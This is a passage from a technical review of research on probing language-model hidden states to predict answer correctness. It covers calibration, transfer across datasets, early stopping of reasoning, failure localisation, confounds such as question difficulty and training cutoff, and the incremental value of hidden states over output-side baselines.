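The probe did best on all seven datasets for Olmo, on five for Qwen and on none for gpt-oss. gpt-oss reasons in writing before it outputs a probability, so it may in effect attempt the question first. Producing that probability takes about as much computation as answering, while the probe takes less than generating one token.

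A low Brier score on SimpleQA is weak evidence that a probe works, because Qwen3-8B got only 3.1 per cent of the questions right. Predicting 3.1 per cent for every question would give a score of at most 0.030, slightly better than the probe's 0.031. The rank correlation between the probe's scores and the true success rates was 0.03, so the probe was almost no help in identifying which questions the model could answer. The same model's probes ranked questions much better on TriviaQA and MATH-500, with correlations of 0.64 and 0.71.

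On trivia, the probe was also roughly as good as measuring agreement among 20 sampled answers, which takes much more compute. The probe's Brier scores for the three models were 0.110, 0.116 and 0.103, against 0.105, 0.124 and 0.141 for sampling. On MATH-500, sampling did clearly better than the probe for Qwen (0.028 against 0.047) but worse for gpt-oss.

Some probes performed badly on datasets they were not trained on. The gpt-oss probe trained on GSM8K, where the model succeeds 96 per cent of the time, had a Brier score of 0.86 on SimpleQA, where the model succeeds 4 per cent of the time. Random scores would have given about 0.30. The probe had presumably learned to predict success. Other probes transferred better. The one trained on TriviaQA scored 0.089 on SimpleQA, and probes trained on MATH did nearly as well on GSM8K as probes trained on GSM8K itself.

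### A direction learned from trivia questions

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, tested whether ranking transfers better. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question, let the model answer at temperature 0, and averaged the states separately for questions it got right and wrong. If these averages are $m_+$ and $m_-$, the score of a new question with hidden state $h$ is

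$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-m)\cdot w}{|w|}, \qquad w = m_+ - m_-, \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(m_+ + m_-)$$

The researchers chose a difference of averages because it is cruder than logistic regression. If it works on new subjects, the signal is probably easy to find in the hidden states. The score is not a probability, so their results concern how well it separates correct answers from incorrect ones (discrimination).

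They tested six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they chose the layer and learned the direction on TriviaQA, then applied it to five other datasets. Three were factual and covered the birth years of notable people, the countries of cities, and the winners of Olympic events. The other two were simple sums, such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and the GSM8K word problems. The table gives AUROCs.

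| Model | TriviaQA | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Simple sums | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
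| Ministral 8B Instruct | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The direction transferred to birth years and cities, sometimes with a higher AUROC than on trivia. Training on 160 questions already gave robust results, and training on 2,560 matched the full set of almost 50,000. On TriviaQA, performance was poor in the early layers and levelled off around the middle of the network, though the best layer was 14 of 32 for Llama 3.1 8B and 76 of 80 for Llama 3.3 70B. The choice of layer also affected transfer. Using layer 32 would have raised the 70B model's AUROC on simple sums from 0.84 to 0.98.

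The threshold didn't always transfer to a new dataset, even when the ranking did. For Ministral 8B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.84 on cities, but a yes-or-no classifier that used a threshold set on trivia was 50 per cent accurate. Learning both the direction and the threshold on cities raised accuracy to 77 per cent.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude from GSM8K that correctness in factual recall and in arithmetic reasoning may be separate signals. The safest conclusion is narrower: a direction learned from trivia doesn't transfer to word problems. The good results on simple sums suggest that arithmetic itself isn't the problem. The models' accuracy on GSM8K was also unusually low, between 11 and 44 per cent. For a 70B model, 36 per cent is so low that the models probably answered with little or no written working. A question-only probe can also work on maths if it is trained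 on mathematical data, as the rank correlations for MATH-500 show.

Some models answered "I don't know" even though the prompt asked for a specific answer. These questions had the lowest scores on average, below even those the model tried to answer and got wrong. The researchers see this as evidence that the direction also measures confidence. That seems plausible, but they had counted "I don't know" as wrong when computing the direction, which partly builds in the link between these responses and low scores. Counting them as wrong may also make the AUROC overstate how useful the direction is, because predicting that a model will decline to answer is less useful than predicting an error that looks like an answer.

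### Is the probe only detecting hard questions?

Among the birth years Mistral 7B gave correctly, those of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein scored highest. A high score could mean that this model has learned the fact, or only that the person is so famous that almost any model would have learned it.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues addressed this with classifiers that used only an embedding of the question, a vector that a separate OpenAI model computes from the text. On TriviaQA, boosted decision trees trained on these embeddings had AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.90 and beat the direction for all six models. Logistic regression, a simpler classifier, beat it for five. So on familiar questions, the question text alone predicted correctness better than this probe did, though a more flexible probe might have done as well as the text.

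The direction beat both text classifiers for every model on birth years, cities and simple sums. The researchers take this as evidence of a signal about the model's own competence that the question text lacks. The result does show that the direction transfers better, but this could also be because the hidden state contains a more portable measure of general difficulty, such as how well known a person is.

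In an earlier study, *FACTCHECKMATE*, Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues (2024) claimed to have ruled out difficulty. They trained small neural networks on the hidden states of questions from four datasets, balancing the data so that guessing would be right about half the time. On Natural Questions, the networks' accuracy ranged from 70 to 79 per cent across 15 models. Adding the answer's hidden states raised accuracy by only about three points on average. Without the last three tokens of the question, accuracy was still 66 to 75 per cent.

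On MMLU, the question-only classifiers scored above 90 per cent for all but one model, which is suspiciously high. The researchers had turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the reference, so the classifiers may have learned to identify questions whose answers are hard to reproduce word for word.

Alnuhait and colleagues tested the difficulty explanation by training the same classifier on Llama-2-7B's word embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer before the model has combined the words. On the medical questions of MedMCQA, the classifier was 52.3 per cent accurate with word embeddings and 72.9 per cent accurate with hidden states. They conclude that difficulty doesn't contribute to the result.

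I don't think this follows.

That conclusion is too strong. Pooled word embeddings discard word order and most of the meaning, so the classifier may have failed because it couldn't detect question difficulty. The later layers could still encode difficulty in a form that a probe can use. The control also covers only one model and one dataset, and the richer text embeddings in *No Answer Needed* predicted success very well. Kadavath and colleagues tested the issue more directly by training each model to predict another's successes, and they found that only a modest part of the signal was specific to the model.

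Alnuhait and colleagues also used their classifier to trigger a correction. When the predicted chance of a factual answer was 0.3 or less, a second network adjusted the last hidden state of the question. With the simplest version of this correction, GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the adjusted model's answers in at least 60 per cent of cases. The researchers used a judge because exact match had missed partial improvements in preliminary tests, so it is unclear how many wrong answers became right.

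### Intermediate answers in a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write out a long trace of their working before they give a final answer. They often reach an answer, re-examine it and try another approach, so a probe can read hidden states at many more points. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether these intermediate answers were correct.

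They first split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "alternatively". Gemini 2.0 Flash then extracted the answer from each chunk, if there was one, and marked it against the reference. Chunks without an answer were merged into the nearest chunk that had one. The probe read the last layer's hidden state at the final token of each chunk. It was a small neural network, but the search for good settings often reduced it to a linear probe. (Averaging hidden states over the whole trace, as Sarfati and colleagues do for forecasting questions, avoids having to find the intermediate answers.)

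The researchers tested six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on three maths datasets and KnowLogic, a set of logic puzzles. They report AUROCs above 0.7 and ECEs below 0.1 when training and test questions came from the same dataset. Their tables contain a few exceptions, including an AUROC of 0.67 on KnowLogic and ECEs of up to 0.14 on AIME. The AIME results are tentative. The best, an AUROC above 0.9 for a 32B model, is based on 104 intermediate answers to 25 problems.

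Good calibration is easier when most answers are right. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH, about 77 per cent of intermediate answers were correct, so a constant score of 0.77 would be almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.18. The probe's ECE of 0.03 is therefore unremarkable by itself, but its Brier score of 0.14 and AUROC of 0.84 show that it also separated right answers from wrong ones.

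The next table shows transfer for the same model, as AUROC / ECE.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes trained on either GSM8K or MATH worked almost as well on the other dataset. On AIME, the KnowLogic probe ranked answers about as well as a probe trained on AIME (AUROC 0.81 against 0.80), but its probabilities were much less well calibrated (ECE 0.31 against 0.10). Part of the MATH probe's calibration error on AIME may come from the lower share of correct answers there, about 35 per cent.

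Zhang and colleagues also read hidden states partway through a chunk, before the model had written the answer. Accuracy was 79 per cent at the end of the chunk, 5 points lower 95 per cent of the way through, 10 points lower halfway through and 14 points lower 10 per cent of the way through, so some information is available early. These figures are hard to judge, though, because always predicting "right" would have been correct about 77 per cent of the time.

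### Stopping early

If a probe can recognise a correct intermediate answer, the model could stop reasoning there. Zhang and colleagues tried this with R1-Distill-Llama-8B on the MATH test set, cutting off each reasoning trace at the first intermediate answer whose probe score exceeded a threshold.

| Rule | Accuracy | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 88.6% | none |
| Stop above 0.9 | 88.6% | 19% |
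| Stop above 0.85 | 88.2% | about 24% |

The paper's headline figure is a 24 per cent saving in tokens, which lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, or about two questions in 500. At equal accuracy, the saving was 19 per cent. Stopping when the probe's score exceeded 0.8 gave 87.4 per cent accuracy, compared with roughly 82.5 per cent for stopping after a fixed number of intermediate answers, with similar token use.

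The researchers conclude that the model has information about correctness that it fails to use. The experiment shows that much of the later reasoning was unnecessary, but not that hidden states are needed to detect this. A rule based on the text, such as stopping when two successive answers agree, might save as much reasoning.

Early exit stops the reasoning when the probe's score is high, but low scores are harder to act on. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had a model pause during its reasoning and write a question to a "teacher", usually another copy of itself. A probe on the hidden states before and after the question predicted how often the model would succeed, with Brier scores from 0.157 for a 1.7B model to 0.121 for a 14B one. When the predicted success rate was low, the teacher answered the question and the model rewrote the step. These interventions ruined correct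 attempts as often as they fixed wrong ones.

### Finding the step where reasoning fails

Repairing a trace would be easier if a probe could identify the step where it went wrong. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can do this in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, using two Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They collected 144,000 traces from each model on hard maths problems.

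They define the failing step by what the model could still have achieved. From many points in a wrong trace, they had the model continue several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. Let $V_t$ be this success rate after step $t$. The best rate still to come is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

and the failing step is the first one at which $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Suppose the success rates after steps 0 to 5 are 0.7, 0.6, 0.05, 0.4, 0.05 and 0. The rate collapses at step 2, but the model corrects itself at step 3, so the failing step is step 4.

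Some wrong traces have no such step. In a "capability gap", the most common kind of failure for both models, the success rate is negligible from the start. In a "near miss", the model could still have reached the right answer from every point tested.

Failing steps tend to come late, at a median of 70 per cent of the way through the trace for the 4B model and 75 per cent for the 8B model. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a rule that always picks a step at a fixed fraction of the trace's length. A prediction counted as a hit if it fell within two steps of the failing step.

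The length rule's most direct competitor was a probe that read the hidden states of the entire finished trace and was trained on labelled failing steps. On 2,289 traces from the 4B model, the probe averaged 46.3 per cent and the length rule 46.9 per cent, with the probe scoring slightly lower in all ten runs. Averaging five copies of the probe beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training schemes.

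Two less direct probes also scored below the length rule. One was trained to estimate the success rates $V_t$, and the other to predict only whether the final answer was right. The researchers ran each probe with two sets of inputs and five random seeds per set, and the rule scored higher in all 20 runs. About two-thirds of the test traces in these runs had been in the success-rate probe's training data, which should have helped it. On the traces held out from that training, both probes still scored below the rule in every run. For the 8B model, the researchers tested only the success-rate probe, which scored 42.9 or 40.5 per cent depending on its inputs, against 50.3 per cent for the rule.

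But a probe on the same layers predicted the final result fairly well. Its AUROC was 0.81 for both models, slightly above the 0.78 and 0.77 of a classifier that used only text features. Its ECE was 0.014 and 0.024. Several things could explain why a probe can predict the final result but not find the failing step.

Predicting whether the final answer is correct only requires scores that differ between traces. A probe that recognised hard problems and gave every step of a trace the same score could therefore have a high AUROC, but it could not locate an error. That requires scores that change within a trace at the step where it goes wrong.

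The training labels don't mark that moment either. They record only the final result, so when the answer is wrong, every step is labeled "wrong", including those before the mistake. Subhnil and colleagues prove that the ideal probe trained on these labels outputs the probability that the final answer will be right, given the hidden states so far. In the example, that probability is already very low at step 2. Whether step 2 is the failing step depends on whether the model later recovers, which can't be determined for certain while the trace is still being written. The researchers acknowledge that their proof doesn't explain why the probe with access to the whole trace failed.

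A probe that predicts final results can also be least useful where help is most needed, on traces that the model can no longer rescue. With a cutoff of 0.5, the 8B model's probe failed to flag 80 per cent of capability gaps and 82 per cent of traces with a failing step, but only 47 per cent of near misses. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states tended to score traces with a failing step lower than near misses, so the hidden states alone don't determine which group scores lower.

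The success of the averaged probe suggests that hidden states contain some information about the failing step, but problems with the data may have made it hard to detect. For about half the traces, the hidden state meant to represent the final step came from an earlier one. The labels are also noisy because each success rate rests on only 4 to 16 continuations. When the researchers labelled some of the traces twice, with different numbers of continuations, about one in ten of those with a failing step in the smaller collection got a different failure type in the larger one. They suspect that this noise is the main obstacle.

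## Controlled comparisons with what the text and output already reveal

Subhnil and colleagues' probe was only slightly better at predicting whether a reasoning trace would succeed than a classifier that used features of the text. Most of the other probes described so far may also have alternatives that perform nearly as well. A high AUROC shows that hidden states predict correctness, but a user who already has the question, the answer and the token probabilities needs to know how much the hidden states improve the prediction.

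### Other things a probe can detect

The topic of a question, its length and any dates in it can all help a probe to predict correctness. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of 500 easy questions right and 30 per cent of 500 hard ones. A probe that detects only whether a question is easy or hard will have an AUROC of 0.81, because 75 per cent of the right answers but only 12.5 per cent of the wrong ones are to easy questions. If the wording shows which group a question is in, a text classifier could reach the same AUROC from the question alone.

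In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), even prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's first attempt at each of 444 programming tasks would be right. The researchers therefore removed the part of each hidden-state dimension that a linear function of length could predict, then compared a probe on what remained with one that used only length. This controls for length but not for topic or difficulty. It is also not enough to show that one weak text classifier fails, as Alnuhait and colleagues did with word embeddings.

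Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found that ten features of the visible text predicted the correctness of freely generated answers at least as well as hidden-state probes did.

### Measuring the gain

Let $S$ be all the output-side information a researcher chooses to include, and $H$ the hidden states. The incremental value of the hidden states is

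$$\Delta_H = \text{AUROC}(S + H) - \text{AUROC}(S)$$

where both predictors learn from the same training answers and face the same test answers. A gain of 0.04 means that adding hidden states puts four more of every hundred pairs of a right and a wrong answer in the correct order.

Many papers make a simpler comparison between the probe alone and a single output-side score, as Orgad and colleagues did with logits. Mishra and colleagues compared their medical probe separately with token entropy, agreement among samples and P(True). Even if a probe beat each of these scores, that wouldn't show that it adds anything to all three combined.

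Incremental value also depends on the baseline. For a given model, the text it has processed fully determines its hidden states, so someone with the model's weights could recompute them from the text. A positive gain therefore means that the baseline classifier missed some information that a better text classifier might extract.

### Five kinds of output information

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) reports the most thorough measurement of this kind. It tests Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two cybersecurity tasks. In the first, open recall, the model reads the description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its catalogue identifier. A response counts as an error only if it contains an identifier that doesn't exist, so a real identifier for the wrong entry doesn't count. The second task is multiple choice with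 four options.

For each task, the baseline used five blocks of information.

| Block | Open recall | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Answer identity | Identifiers in the response | Chosen letter |
| Surface form | Length, layout, number and position of identifiers | Option lengths and word overlap |
| Text | Full response | Text of the chosen option |
| Generation signals | Token probabilities, agreement among samples, stated confidence | Probabilities of the four letters, agreement among samples |
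| Prompt | Prompt text and task type | Question and all options |

The researchers combined the blocks by stacking. They first fitted a separate logistic regression to each block, which gave every response five error scores. A second logistic regression then learned how much weight to give each score. They trained it on scores for responses the first models had not seen, so that it would not rely on scores those models had memorised. The version with hidden states also received a sixth score, from a logistic regression on one layer at a depth they chose in advance, about 70 per cent of the way through the network.

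The last column of the results is the gain divided by the distance between the baseline and a perfect AUROC of 1.

| Model and task | Output side | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, open recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, open recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
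| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 17% |

All five gains have 95 per cent intervals above zero, so hidden states add some information beyond the text and output. But their performance when used alone doesn't reliably indicate how much they add, since they perform best alone on open recall, where they add least.

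The last two rows differ only in how much text the baseline could use. Qwen usually replied with a single letter, while Llama's median response was 886 characters because it explained its choice. Adding the full response to the text block improved the baseline and cut the gain by about a third. The text classifier used counts of words and short character sequences, so a language model reading the same explanations might reduce the gain further.

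### Why the gains on open recall are so small

On open recall, whether an identifier exists in the catalogue almost determines the label. Qwen's responses often repeated the same identifiers, and the researchers split the data by prompt, so an identifier in the test data had usually appeared in the training data too. A classifier could memorise the fabricated identifiers without any general ability to recognise them. The identifiers alone gave an AUROC of 0.9826, and the full baseline reached 0.9889, so adding even a perfect predictor could have raised the baseline's AUROC by only 0.0111.

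The gains on the two tasks are much closer when measured as a share of the remaining gap, at 14 per cent for recall and 16 to 24 per cent for multiple choice. This suggests that much of the difference between the gains of 0.0016 and 0.0289 is a ceiling effect, though such ratios are unstable when the gap is this small.

Li and colleagues tried to split the data so that no identifier appeared on both sides, but shared prompts and identifiers linked 99 per cent of the responses into one group. They instead divided the identifiers into five sets and tested on one set at a time, counting only identifiers from that set. For Qwen, the baseline fell to 0.809 and the gain rose to 0.0285, which is 15 per cent of the remaining gap. This result supports the ceiling explanation, although the task is somewhat different because the labels and hidden states changed along with the split.

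### Weak baselines and unused output

Reporting only the gain from adding hidden states can make a worse predictor look better. On Qwen's multiple-choice questions, leaving out the generation signals lowered the baseline from 0.820 to 0.568 and raised the gain from 0.029 to 0.257, which made the hidden states look far more valuable. But the combined predictor's score fell from 0.849 to 0.825.

A smaller distortion remained in the full baseline. Its five stacked blocks had an AUROC of 0.8198 on these questions, slightly below the 0.8256 of the generation signals alone. The combined predictor's lead is 0.029 over the full baseline but 0.023 over the generation signals, so about a fifth of the reported gain only makes up for what stacking lost.

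The model's visible answer can be an especially weak baseline. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and a single edit had made each of the others invalid. The model answered yes every time. A probe nevertheless separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even for argument structures not in its training data.

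Most of the knowledge that the model seems not to express was already in its output logits. The logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887 with no training. This difference was so high overall that even invalid conclusions got a "yes". Moving the threshold by an amount chosen using other argument structures raised accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's lead over the logit difference was only 0.008.

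### Separating the training cutoff from what a model knows

Dates are another confound. Researchers can easily collect questions a model can't answer by asking about events after its training cutoff, the date when its training text ends. If the remaining questions are easy ones about older events, "correct" and "before the cutoff" become almost the same label. A probe can then predict correctness by detecting that a question mentions 2025.

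Vladimir Kazei created the question set ConfabQA for *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* to distinguish these. Of its 784 questions, 296 concern facts from before the cutoff, 143 of them well known and 153 obscure, and 488 concern later events. One obscure question is who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Academy Awards. The answer, Rod Steiger, was probably in the training data, but a small model may well get it wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62 per cent of the well-known questions correctly, 33 per cent of the obscure ones and 19 per cent of the later ones.

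Kazei compared the probe, which reads the last prompt token, with four classifiers without access to hidden states. The first used the words of the question. The second used simple measurements, such as the question's length and the year it mentions. The third added the subject area, and the fourth added the category (well-known, obscure or later), which is in effect a human estimate of difficulty. The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-1.7B's answers that each method correctly classified as right or wrong.

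| Questions | Guessing the more common outcome | Best prompt-only classifier | Probe | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 70.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | +2.4 |
| Before the cutoff | 52.7 | 81.8 | 84.8 | +3.0 |
| Obscure only | 66.7 | 83.0 | 80.5 | −2.5 |

These three leads are differences in accuracy between two separate predictors, so they don't measure incremental value as defined above. All three are within the variation between test folds, which was 3 to 6 points. The size of the lead also depends on the baseline. On questions from before the cutoff, the probe was 32 points better than guessing the more common outcome but only 3 points better than a prompt-only classifier.

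Llama 3.2 3B is an extreme case of the cutoff confound. It correctly answered 81 per cent of the questions from before the cutoff and 0.2 per cent of the later ones. Its probe was 94.3 per cent accurate, only 2.5 points better than the best prompt-only classifier, which reached 91.8 per cent.

### A much larger lead for Llama

The results were different on PopQA and TriviaQA, where dates matter less. Kazei drew samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so guessing would be 50 per cent accurate. Llama's probe beat the best prompt-only classifier by 24.9 points on PopQA and 21.3 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3-1.7B, the leads were 4.4 and 9.6 points. Model size doesn't seem to explain the difference, since Qwen3-4B has more parameters than the Llama model but its lead on PopQA was only 5.8 points.

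Some of Llama's lead comes from detecting refusals. Llama declined to answer 63 per cent of the PopQA questions, and the first analysis counted those responses as wrong. With refusals removed, the leads were 20.8 and 17.7 points, so most of the signal came from answers the model attempted. Kazei suggests that Llama's training may explain the difference, because it included a stage that taught the model to refuse questions it tended to get wrong. No experiment has tested this by changing the training of a single model.

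As described earlier, the Llama probe kept most of its advantage over guessing the more common outcome when it was transferred between datasets. The advantage that remained could still come entirely from information in the question text.

The prompt-only classifiers were also fairly crude. None had information about how well known a person or thing is, and a classifier can hardly learn this from the words of a few hundred questions. A language model's hidden states may well contain it. The richer text embeddings that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used as a baseline beat their probe on TriviaQA, so a probe's 20-point lead over a word-count classifier could still partly reflect how well known the subjects of the questions are.

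### Using another model as the baseline

A second language model's hidden states can help control for fame and difficulty. The second model receives the same question and has learned similar facts, but it has no access to the first model's internal computation. If its hidden states predict the first model's success as well as the first model's own hidden states do, the comparison provides no evidence of a signal specific to the first model.

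*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) compares probes that predict a model's correctness from its own hidden states with probes that use another model's. It tests Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual datasets and two maths datasets. All probes read the hidden state at the question's last token, before the model answers. On the full test sets, another model's hidden states predicted correctness about as well as the model's own for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three on maths.

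The researchers point out that this could hide a real difference, because any two of these models were typically both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of maths questions. A probe on Gemma's hidden states could therefore predict Llama's success quite well by predicting Gemma's. To remove this shortcut, they tested the trained probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these questions, a model's own hidden states predicted its success better than the other model's did in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5 per cent, but they still had no advantage on maths.

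The result on factual questions is good evidence for a model-specific signal, in line with the small difference that Kadavath and colleagues found between their two models. The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the selection of questions puts the rival probe at a disadvantage. On those questions, anything in Gemma's hidden states that correctly predicts Gemma's success gives the wrong prediction for Llama. The gain would be smaller for a user who sees all kinds of questions. The same disadvantage applied on maths, which makes the lack of any gap there more convincing.

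### A gain of 0.243 that shrank to 0.053

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) shows how a large gain can change when the baseline includes difficulty. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The questions were synthetic logic problems that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown.

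The probe used the hidden states of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and the test included only responses that had not yet stated an answer. On the first set of questions, the hidden states had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probabilities of those tokens. However, prompt length and the number of steps in the required proof alone reached 0.686.

Kirin then generated 1,164 new questions and fixed the analysis in advance. The new baseline could include six facts about each question, among them its proof depth, its number of rules and which option was correct.

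| Questions and baseline | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, log-probabilities | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, log-probabilities | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, log-probabilities and question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |

The better baseline explains only part of the drop from 0.243 to 0.053. The gain had already fallen to 0.153 on the new questions, which were all at the two deepest levels of proof. Kirin also changed the combined predictor, because the earlier version gave the baseline features almost no weight.

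The final gain is of borderline statistical significance. Only 59 of the 735 test answers were wrong, and when Kirin varied how the questions were split into cross-validation folds, the interval for the gain excluded zero in 16 of 31 versions. The baseline was also unrealistically strong in one respect, because it used information about which option was correct, which nobody using the system would have.

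### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question fully controls for the question's difficulty, which question features can never do. Kirin had 73 such pairs in the second test set, and the probe gave the right answer the higher score in 74 per cent of them. The log-probabilities and question features did so in 52 per cent, about the same as guessing. So the probe's score reflected something about the particular response as well as the difficulty of the question.

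That information was also visible in the text. A simple classifier based on word and character counts, given the prompt and the same 48 tokens, picked the right answer in 75 per cent of the pairs. DeBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for this purpose, did so in 72 per cent.

The probe may have been detecting how early an answer reached its final option, rather than whether it was correct. In 78 per cent of all 237 pairs in the second set, including those from the training questions, the wrong answer reached its final option before the right one did. In those pairs, a probe that had not been trained on the question scored the right answer higher 76 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent in the rest. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it needs confirming on new data.

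The finding also didn't clearly extend beyond this model and task. The probe scored the right answer higher in 53 per cent of pairs on GSM8K, and in 57 per cent on logic questions answered by a closely related model. Both results are consistent with guessing, but the intervals are wide enough that a modest effect is also possible.

### When a small gain still matters

The gain can be near zero even when hidden states predict correctness well. Qwen's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.94 on open recall but added almost nothing, because the baseline already captured nearly all the information they could contribute. A large gain doesn't establish that a model knows its own abilities, since the baseline may be too weak to detect hard questions.

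A probe can also be a useful replacement for the baseline because it needs fewer responses. On the multiple-choice questions, Li and colleagues' baseline drew on six responses to each question, while the hidden states came from one. Hidden states alone still scored slightly higher than the whole baseline for Qwen (0.829 against 0.820), and for Llama they stayed ahead after the full response was included (0.792 against 0.769). Someone who can generate only one response per question might reasonably choose the probe if they have access to the hidden states and enough labelled answers to train it. The researchers did not measure how much computation the probe uses, but applying a linear probe to a saved hidden state takes far less than generating another answer.

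Kirin's early probe can score a response after 48 tokens, before the response can be compared with other finished ones. Once four responses to a question were complete, the early probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that used the question features and the responses' agreement, length and confidence.

Probing later in the response did help with decisions about single responses. Kirin used a probe on the reasoning up to the final-answer line to choose which 70 per cent of responses to accept. Of the accepted responses, 92.6 per cent were correct, compared with 88.4 per cent when the choice was based only on length and confidence features. Many of these responses had already stated their conclusion by that point, so the probe was assessing nearly finished answers rather than predicting correctness early.

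### Controls for future studies

A study that claims hidden states add something should have most of these controls:

- A baseline that combines the question, the answer, token probabilities and agreement among samples, trained on the same labelled answers as the probe. The paper should give the AUROC of the baseline, of the hidden states and of both together, since a weak baseline inflates the gain.
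- Features for difficulty and date and, where the data allow it, pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question.
- A strong text classifier, such as a fine-tuned language model, and a probe on another model's hidden states. The classifier tests whether the information is visible in the text, and the other model tests whether it is specific to the model under study.
- Training and test sets that don't share questions, or names and identifiers that determine the label. Kirin reports that an earlier paper on the same model had inflated results because closely related items ended up on both sides.
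- Reliable labels. With a limit of 224 tokens, only 61 per cent of Ouro-RLTT's GSM8K answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94 per cent of the answers that gave a readable result were correct, so many of the earlier "errors" were responses that had run out of space. Villuri and colleagues also found that rough automatic marking could create an apparent probe signal that even survived transfer tests.
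- For claims about prediction before the answer, a check that the response hasn't already stated one. In one of Kirin's earlier tests, 56 per cent of the responses with a readable answer had given the correct conclusion before the point where the probe stopped reading.
- Separate results without refusals, and at least two model families. On PopQA, someone who tested only Qwen would have concluded that hidden states add little to the question text, and someone who tested only Llama would have concluded the opposite.

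## Causal experiments on what the signal represents

Even a probe that passes every control for text and output shows only that something in the hidden states correlates with correctness. The signal could be the model's estimate of whether its answer is true. It could also measure recall, meaning how firmly training linked the answer to the subject of the question, or commitment, meaning the model's tendency to stand behind an answer rather than withdraw it. The three usually agree, because models tend to recall true facts more firmly and stand by them more often. Researchers have looked for cases where they differ, such as when a model firmly recalls something false or commits to a wrong answer. They have also changed hidden states directly to see how the model's behaviour changes.

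### How a model recalls a fact

Geva and colleagues traced recall in GPT-2 and GPT-J by blocking attention between chosen positions for several layers at a time. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent. From these and related tests, they inferred that recall has three stages. In "Beats Music is owned by", early feedforward steps add attributes of the company to the hidden state at "Music". Attention then brings the relation, ownership, to the last token. Finally, attention in the upper layers uses the relation to extract "Apple" from the subject's hidden state. They observed this kind of extraction in about 70 per cent of predictions. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*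 (2025) found a difference in Qwen-based models, where early attention layers contribute more than feedforward steps at the last subject token.

### Errors with and without a link to the subject

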